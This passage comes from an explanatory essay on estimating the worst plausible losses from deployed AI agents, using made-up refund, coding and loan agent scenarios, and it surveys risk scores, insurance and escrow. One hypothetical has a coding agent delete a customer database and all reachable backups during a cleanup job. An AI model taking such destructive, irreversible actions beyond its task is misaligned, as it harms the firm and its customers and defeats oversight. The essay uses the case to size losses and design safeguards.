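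Their method also produces something close to prices. To find the cheapest acceptable safeguards, they calculate how much the deployer would save by loosening each limit. Loosening the limit on data exposure by one point saves 0.48 units of safeguard cost, and loosening the limit on compliance breaches by one point saves 0.30. A deployer that is content with both limits is therefore acting as if a point of data exposure were about 1.6 times as bad as a compliance point. Setting the limits still requires the value judgement that a single number hides in an exchange rate, but a board can see and debate the limits.

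A single number leaves out who bears the harm and whether anyone can undo it. It also makes it look as if a company may cause any harm it can pay for. The $8 million settlement is what two parties agreed on after an injury, which depends on their lawyers and on how much each wanted to avoid a trial. It doesn't mean a company may injure someone whenever the benefit exceeds $8 million. Separate numbers with firm limits avoid this problem, but a deployer often can't use them to determine which of two agents is riskier.

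Suppose one agent's worst plausible failure loses $2 million and leaks 100 customer records, while another's loses $1 million and leaks 5,000 records. If the losses are kept separate, neither agent is worse on both measures. At $100 per leaked record, the totals are $2.01 million and $1.5 million, so the first agent is riskier. At $300 they are $2.03 million and $2.5 million, so the second is riskier. The two are equally risky at about $204 per record. A deployer that reports this break-even price with the separate figures can rank the agents knowing only whether a leaked record costs more or less than $204.

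## Estimating the figure for a use case, and what it is used for

To estimate damage potential, a deployer chooses the worst scenario it finds plausible and estimates all four kinds of loss in that scenario. The inputs for the three use cases here are made up for illustration. Each loss is a range because a deployer rarely knows an input exactly before anything has gone wrong.

### A retailer's refund agent

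An online retailer's agent handles 2,000 conversations an hour and may refund up to $200 in each. After a faulty update it wrongly pays out the full $200 in 30% of conversations, and staff stop it after six hours. The ceiling formula gives the direct loss:

2,000 × 0.30 × $200 × 6 = $720,000

If staff noticed the fault after three hours, the loss would halve from $720,000 to $360,000. If the fault affected every conversation for six hours, the loss would be $2.4 million. Nothing outside the model prevents this, so it is the top of the range.

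The other kinds of loss are small. Suppose the retailer switches the agent off for a day on which 48,000 people would normally contact it. If 1% to 3% of them buy elsewhere, at a margin of $30 each, the indirect loss is $14,000 to $43,000. Overpaid customers have no loss to sue over, but taking the money back from their cards without asking could lead to complaints, so the regulatory loss might reach $50,000. Few customers leave a shop because it overpaid them, so $100,000 is a generous allowance for reputational loss.

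If the payment processor limits this agent's payouts to $100,000 a day, the agent in the original scenario reaches the cap after 50 minutes, and the direct loss is $100,000 instead of $720,000. A fault that runs past midnight can use up two days' caps, so the top of the range is $200,000. Once the cap is reached, customers who are owed a refund also have to wait until the next day.

### A coding agent with access to live systems

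A software firm has 800 business customers, each paying $500 a month. Its coding agent has credentials for the live systems. During a cleanup job, the agent deletes the customer database and every backup it can reach. The firm is offline for two days before it restores a week-old copy stored elsewhere.

Ten people each spend five to twenty working days on repairs at $800 a day, which costs $40,000 to $160,000. If the firm also waives half a month's fees for everyone, the direct loss rises to $360,000.

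At an 80% margin, a customer who would have stayed another three years is worth $14,400. If 5% to 25% of customers leave because of the outage, the indirect loss is $576,000 to $2.88 million.

The contracts limit each customer's claim to a year's fees, or $6,000. If between 10 and 100 customers recover that much, the regulatory loss is $60,000 to $600,000. If all 800 customers claimed the full amount, the loss would be $4.8 million, more than the loss from customers leaving, but few could prove that much damage from a two-day outage. Another 10 to 40 companies that were about to sign up choose a rival after reading the news, which makes the reputational loss $144,000 to $576,000.

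Changing one input at a time shows which matters most. Each extra percentage point of customers who leave adds $115,200 to the loss, while doubling the repair time from ten days to twenty adds only $80,000. The firm should therefore focus on estimating and preventing departures, which probably depend mostly on how long the service is down and whether customers get their data back. If a tested backup that the agent couldn't access restored the service in two hours and only 1% of customers left, the indirect loss would be about $115,000.

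### A bank's loan agent

A regional bank's agent decides 50,000 loan applications a year. An update makes it give too much weight to postcodes and wrongly refuse 4% of applicants, most of them from one ethnic group. The bank finds out after 18 months, when the agent has wrongly refused 3,000 people.

Compensation of $1,000 to $5,000 each totals $3 million to $15 million. A penalty might add $2 million to $10 million. The lender Earnest paid $2.5 million in Massachusetts, which is near the bottom of that range. In a bad case the regulator also bans automated decisions for a year, and staff have to decide 50,000 applications by hand at $60 each, which costs another $3 million. The regulatory loss is therefore $5 million to $28 million.

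Re-examining 75,000 old applications at $10 to $20 each causes a direct loss of $750,000 to $1.5 million. The wrongly refused applicants borrowed elsewhere, so the bank lost $300 to $800 in profit on each loan, or $900,000 to $2.4 million in total. If 1,000 to 4,000 existing customers, each worth $750, leave over the news, the reputational loss is $750,000 to $3 million.

The reputational figure is the least certain of these. Armour and colleagues measured the average fall in share price at UK firms that had harmed their customers. If the bank were listed and worth $2 billion, the same fall would mean a loss of $46 million, more than all the other losses together. This is at least fifteen times the estimate from counting the customers who leave, and the bank should report both results.

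The analyst also has to estimate the loss from the opposite fault, approving bad loans. If the agent approved 3,000 bad loans of $10,000 each and the bank recovered half the money, the direct loss would be $15 million. That is less than the top of the range for wrongful refusals, so the refusals determine the damage potential.

| Loss, in millions of dollars | Refund agent, no cap | Refund agent, daily cap | Coding agent | Loan agent |
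|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.36–2.40 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.04–0.36 | 0.75–1.50 |
| Indirect | 0.01–0.04 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.58–2.88 | 0.90–2.40 |
| Regulatory | 0–0.05 | 0–0.05 | 0.06–0.60 | 5.00–28.00 |
| Reputational | 0–0.10 | 0–0.10 | 0.14–0.58 | 0.75–3.00 |
| Total | 0.4–2.6 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.8–4.4 | 7.4–34.9 |

Direct loss is the largest kind for the refund agent, indirect loss for the coding agent and regulatory loss for the loan agent. The losses in a column can be added because they follow from one scenario, but the highest totals assume that every input turns out badly at once.

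### Typical, average and severe losses

Because losses often have a heavy tail, the middle of a range is a poor estimate of the average. Analysts often use a lognormal distribution for this, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal bell curve. Delegation Risk Framework's *Damage Distributions*, a web page of rough estimates for AI agents, gives one for a major regulatory action. Its median is $2 million, and σ, which measures the spread of the logarithm, is 1.3. The mean of a lognormal distribution is

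median × e^(σ²/2) = $2 million × 2.33 ≈ $4.7 million

About three-quarters of the losses on this curve are smaller than the mean. One in twenty is larger than about $17 million (the page prints $25 million, which doesn't match its own formula). For the same kind of event, $2 million is a typical loss, $4.7 million is the figure to budget for, and $17 million is closer to the damage potential.

The page gives this curve a low confidence rating. It also suggests multiplying regulatory losses by two to five for financial firms, which would raise the bank's median regulatory loss to between $4 million and $10 million.

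### Setting limits, review and autonomy

A deployer can use the figure once it has decided how much it is willing to lose in one incident. If the retailer sets that limit at $500,000, it can't run the agent without a cap, because the agent could lose $2.6 million.

Indirect, regulatory and reputational losses could take up $193,000 of the $500,000, which leaves $307,000 for wrong refunds. A fault can use up two daily caps, so the daily cap can be at most about $150,000. If rightful refunds normally come to $30,000 a day, a cap of $100,000 also leaves room for a busy day.

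By the same calculation, a fault in every conversation would cost $400,000 an hour with no cap, so someone would have to be available at all hours to stop the agent within 46 minutes. If the retailer cut the agent's refund limit from $200 to $50 and had staff handle larger refunds, that person would have about three hours.

The deployer can also choose how independently the agent works. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the role of the person using the agent. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, a consultant gives advice when the agent asks, an approver signs off on risky steps, and an observer only watches. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a deployer can give a very capable agent little independence.

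The software firm could require an approver for every change to its live systems. Like the manufacturer's reviewer, the approver would make a failure less likely but leave the damage potential at $4.4 million. Removing the agent's permission to delete backups would lower the damage potential.

At the bank, having a loan officer approve each decision might not make the failure much less likely, because an officer who sees one application at a time can't see a pattern across thousands. A quarterly test comparing refusal rates between groups could catch the fault after about 500 wrongful refusals instead of 3,000. Compensation would then be $0.5 million to $2.5 million.

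### What a score hides

A company with hundreds of agents may not have time to estimate a loss figure for each one, but it can sort them quickly with a score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including blast radius, reversibility, data sensitivity and the actions it may take. An agent is high-risk if it scores a 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous. Otherwise, it is medium-risk if its highest score is a 2. High-risk agents get the strictest controls, such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, and may need the board's approval.

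ARC also averages the twelve scores, but the average never changes the tier. The average can exceed 1 only if some dimension scores at least 2, and one such score already makes the agent medium-risk. The highest score therefore determines the tier, so low scores can't dilute a high one as they can in DREAD's totals.

All three use cases are high-risk under ARC. The refund agent can carry out transactions, the coding agent can do irreversible damage, and the loan agent handles regulated data. The tier is the same whether the damage potential is $2.6 million or $35 million. It also does not change when the retailer adds the daily cap, because the score for actions depends on whether an agent can make payments, not on how much it can pay.

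Liu and colleagues' examples show how much the result depends on the person scoring. They give a typical transaction agent 15 points and a medium rating, while an agent that only supports decisions gets 17 points and a high rating because it handles regulated data. But they give the transaction agent a 1 for the actions it may take, which in their rubric means that an agent can only read or advise. An agent that carries out payments should get a 3, which would make it high-risk. They acknowledge that the scoring is subjective.

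*Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) uses an impact score from 1 to 10 that comes closer to damage potential, because it is defined as the maximum potential financial or operational harm. An agent that only looks up information gets 1, one that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker gets 5, and one that controls trades or credit decisions without human confirmation gets 10. The manager of the business line assigns the score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it.

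They then combine impact I with autonomy A, from 1 to 5, and a tool score T, which is higher for irreversible tools and can't exceed 20:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Their example of a credit-decision agent has I = 10, A = 5 and T = 9.5, so R is 33.8 out of a possible 38, which is in the most serious tier (28.5 and above). If a loan officer had to approve every decision, A would be 1 and R would drop to 9.8, well inside the least serious tier. But the worst case would be just as bad if the officer approved everything by reflex. R is therefore closer to expected loss, and a deployer interested in damage potential should look at I alone.

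Even the score I leaves out the scale of the business. A lender that decides 500 applications a year gets the same score of 10 as one that decides 50,000, although the larger lender could wrong a hundred times as many people. The manager could lower I after adding a spending cap, but without a dollar scale nobody could say by how much.

Scores are still useful for a first pass. ARC's list would remind an analyst to ask about long-term memory or the ways data can leave, which are easy to forget when estimating costs. A company could score every agent and then estimate losses only for those in the highest tier.

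### Which losses insurance will cover

Insurance can move part of a loss to somebody else, but it covers some kinds much better than others.

The usual insurance policies might not cover the refund agent's $720,000. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, and Chubb, one of the largest insurers, warns in its guide *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* that many crime policies "do not cover pure error". According to Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, a cyber policy usually requires a security, privacy or media event, and nobody broke into the retailer's systems.

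Newer products cover some of these errors. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the insurer Cowbell plans to start selling a policy in January 2027 that covers misdirected transactions and runaway AI charges for small and medium-sized US businesses. Zhu also describes performance warranties, which pay out when a model's measured accuracy falls below an agreed level. They suit tasks such as fraud scoring, but the payment may not match the actual loss.

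Even when a policy covers the error, the payout can depend on how the insurer counts events. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), from the London law firm Stewarts, notes that thousands of agent actions might count as one event or as many. The refund agent made 3,600 wrong payments of $200. With a deductible of $10,000 per event, the retailer recovers $710,000 if the payments count as one event and nothing if each counts separately.

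Recovering the indirect loss caused by the coding agent depends on business-interruption cover, which companies often buy as part of a cyber policy. No attack took place, so the policy must also cover a "system failure". Such cover usually ends a limited time after the interruption, so the firm would still bear most of the three years of lost margin from departed customers.

Court awards and legal defence are easier to insure. Professional liability insurance (also called errors and omissions) covers customers' losses from a faulty service, and general liability covers injuries and damaged property. If a company's agent attacks somebody, Stewarts notes that a claim on the company's professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act by the company, so showing that the agent went rogue is unlikely to be enough. Many policies also exclude intentional acts. Stewarts argues that an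 agent's "deliberate" attack shouldn't count as the company's intention, because intent is a state of a human mind, but it isn't yet clear whether insurers will argue otherwise.

Whether an insurer may pay a fine depends on the country and the type of penalty, and Chubb lists the insurability of penalties as a point of dispute between insurers and customers. In its entry on unfair credit decisions, Chubb warns that regulators may pursue "non-insurable penalties" and that some policies exclude pricing decisions. Of the bank's $28 million loss, insurance probably would not cover the $10 million penalty or the $3 million for deciding applications by hand, but it might cover the $15 million in compensation.

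Reputational loss has the weakest insurance cover. Directors' and officers' insurance can pay out when shareholders sue over a fall in the share price, but it doesn't cover the loss of customers. Trout and colleagues report that some standalone AI policies cover reputational harm. Such policies currently have limits of up to $50 million, but they are expensive and often narrow.

| Kind of loss | Policy most likely to pay | Where cover tends to fail |
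|---|---|---|
| Direct | Crime insurance after a fraud; new AI policies after a mistake | Errors without fraud or a security breach |
| Indirect | Business interruption within a cyber policy | Failures without an attack; customers who leave later |
| Regulatory | Professional or general liability, for awards and legal costs | Fines; AI exclusions |
| Reputational | A few standalone AI policies | Most policies don't pay for lost trust |

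Insurers are also removing AI coverage from older policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has written three optional exclusions for general liability policies. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest excludes injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation that arise from generative AI, and the other two exclude only parts of that. Trout and colleagues quote the standard definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create content or responses, so it would include practically every agent built on a language model. US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed.

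Stewarts warns that a broadly worded AI exclusion could apply whenever AI played any part in causing a loss, even if the main cause was something the policy covers. Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower exclusion for losses caused by failures of the underlying model, since those could affect thousands of customers at once. But an insurer would often need detailed logs to tell a model failure from a mistake in the deployer's own settings. A deployer without logs could have no evidence in a dispute over the cause.

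For a typical deployer, the terms of the available cover are a bigger problem than the amount. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* quotes the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, who says that the billions in cover that the largest AI developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The losses in all three use cases here would fit under a $50 million limit, if the policy covered them.

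Chubb advises companies to ask their broker how every policy they hold would respond to at least three AI scenarios. Worked estimates like the three above can serve as those scenarios. When setting an agent's permissions, a deployer should use the full estimated loss and ignore insurance, because an insurer can refuse a claim. The loss left after dependable cover is more relevant to how much money to hold in reserve.

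### Escrow and collateral for agent transactions

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose arranging protection before the agent handles any money, whereas insurance normally pays after a loss. Their Agentic Risk Standard sets rules for paying an agent's provider and compensating its user. Hua's reason is that making failure less likely still leaves the user unprotected, because "probability is not a guarantee" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*).

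The standard treats the agent's fee separately from the money the agent handles. A third party holds the fee in escrow and releases it only after an evaluator has checked the work. For a report or a set of slides, where the user risks little more than the fee, the standard provides no other protection.

A trade or a currency exchange needs more, because the agent has to receive the user's money before anyone can check the result. In Hua and colleagues' example, a user named Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

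1. Andy and the provider sign an agreement with a fee of $2, which goes into escrow.
2. An underwriter, who takes on the risk for a price, examines the job and asks Andy for a premium of $0.20 and the provider for $1 of collateral.
3. Once both have paid, the $10 goes to the agent, which makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
4. If the evaluator accepts the result, the provider receives the fee and gets the collateral back.
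5. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and the underwriter repays the loss up to the policy's limit. The provider can lose the collateral.

If Andy won't pay the premium or the provider won't post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk. With cover, a complete failure costs Andy only the $0.20 premium instead of $10. If the provider forfeits its $1 collateral, the underwriter pays the other $9, so it breaks even at a failure rate of about 2.2%.

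Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium equalled the underwriter's expected loss, users' losses fell by 61%. When it was twice that, fewer users bought cover and losses fell by only 24%. These percentages don't count the premiums users paid, so they overstate the savings. When premiums match expected losses, the underwriter on average pays back only what users pay in. Users mainly gain protection from a large loss, and providers bear part of the cost through their collateral.

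With the lower premium, the simulated underwriter ended $1,412 in debt, and Hua and colleagues conclude that it has to charge more than its expected loss. The debt reflects bad luck in one run with a few large losses, since a premium equal to the expected loss breaks even on average. The conclusion still holds, because bad luck can bankrupt an underwriter with no reserve.

The standard could limit direct loss to the premium for a deployer that hires somebody else's agent to trade. It would do much less for the three use cases. The software firm would recover the coding agent's fee but would not be compensated for the customers it lost. Hua and colleagues note that harms such as defamation, biased outputs and lost privacy have no agreed monetary value, so an underwriter can't easily price them. They also see pricing risk, not the payment rules, as the main obstacle.

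### When a rough estimate is good enough

One objection is that these figures are guesswork. Nobody knows whether 5% or 25% of the software firm's customers would leave, and multiplying guesses together can make the result look like a measurement.

The retailer can look up how many conversations its agent handles and how much it may refund. The share of faulty conversations can't exceed 100%. The time needed to stop the agent is uncertain, but the retailer can measure it by staging a fault at three in the morning and timing the response. If the payment processor caps refunds, the cap determines the largest part of the loss.

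An estimate only has to be accurate enough for the decision. The retailer won't accept a loss above $500,000, and without a cap the agent could lose $2.6 million. That estimate would have to be more than five times too high before the retailer could safely run the agent without a cap, so a more precise figure wouldn't change the decision.

The software firm faces a closer decision. Suppose a separate backup costs $20,000 a year and would prevent nearly all of the loss. If the loss is $0.8 million, the backup pays for itself when the chance of the failure is above about 2.4% a year. If it is $4.4 million, a chance of about 0.5% is enough. A firm that puts the chance at 10% should buy the backup whichever figure is right. One that puts it at 1% needs a better estimate, and the departure rate is the input to work on. It could start by asking how many customers left after earlier outages. (A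 firm that couldn't survive losing $4.4 million has a reason to buy the backup even at 0.1%.)

An order-of-magnitude estimate is therefore enough when every value in the range leads to the same decision, as often happens when deciding whether to add a cap, remove a permission or keep a backup out of the agent's reach. Choosing an insurance limit requires a more precise estimate. The bank's range runs from $7.4 million to $34.9 million, so a $10 million policy might cover nearly all of the loss or less than a third of it. Before buying, the bank should look for settlements in similar cases, because compensation per person accounts for more of that range than any other input.

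Bias is a more serious problem than imprecision. The manager who wants to launch the agent often supplies the inputs, and may choose the low end of every range. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose having a second person countersign their impact score, but this helps only if that person can see each input and its source. After a failure, even a small one, the company can also use a written list of inputs to compare its estimate with what happened.
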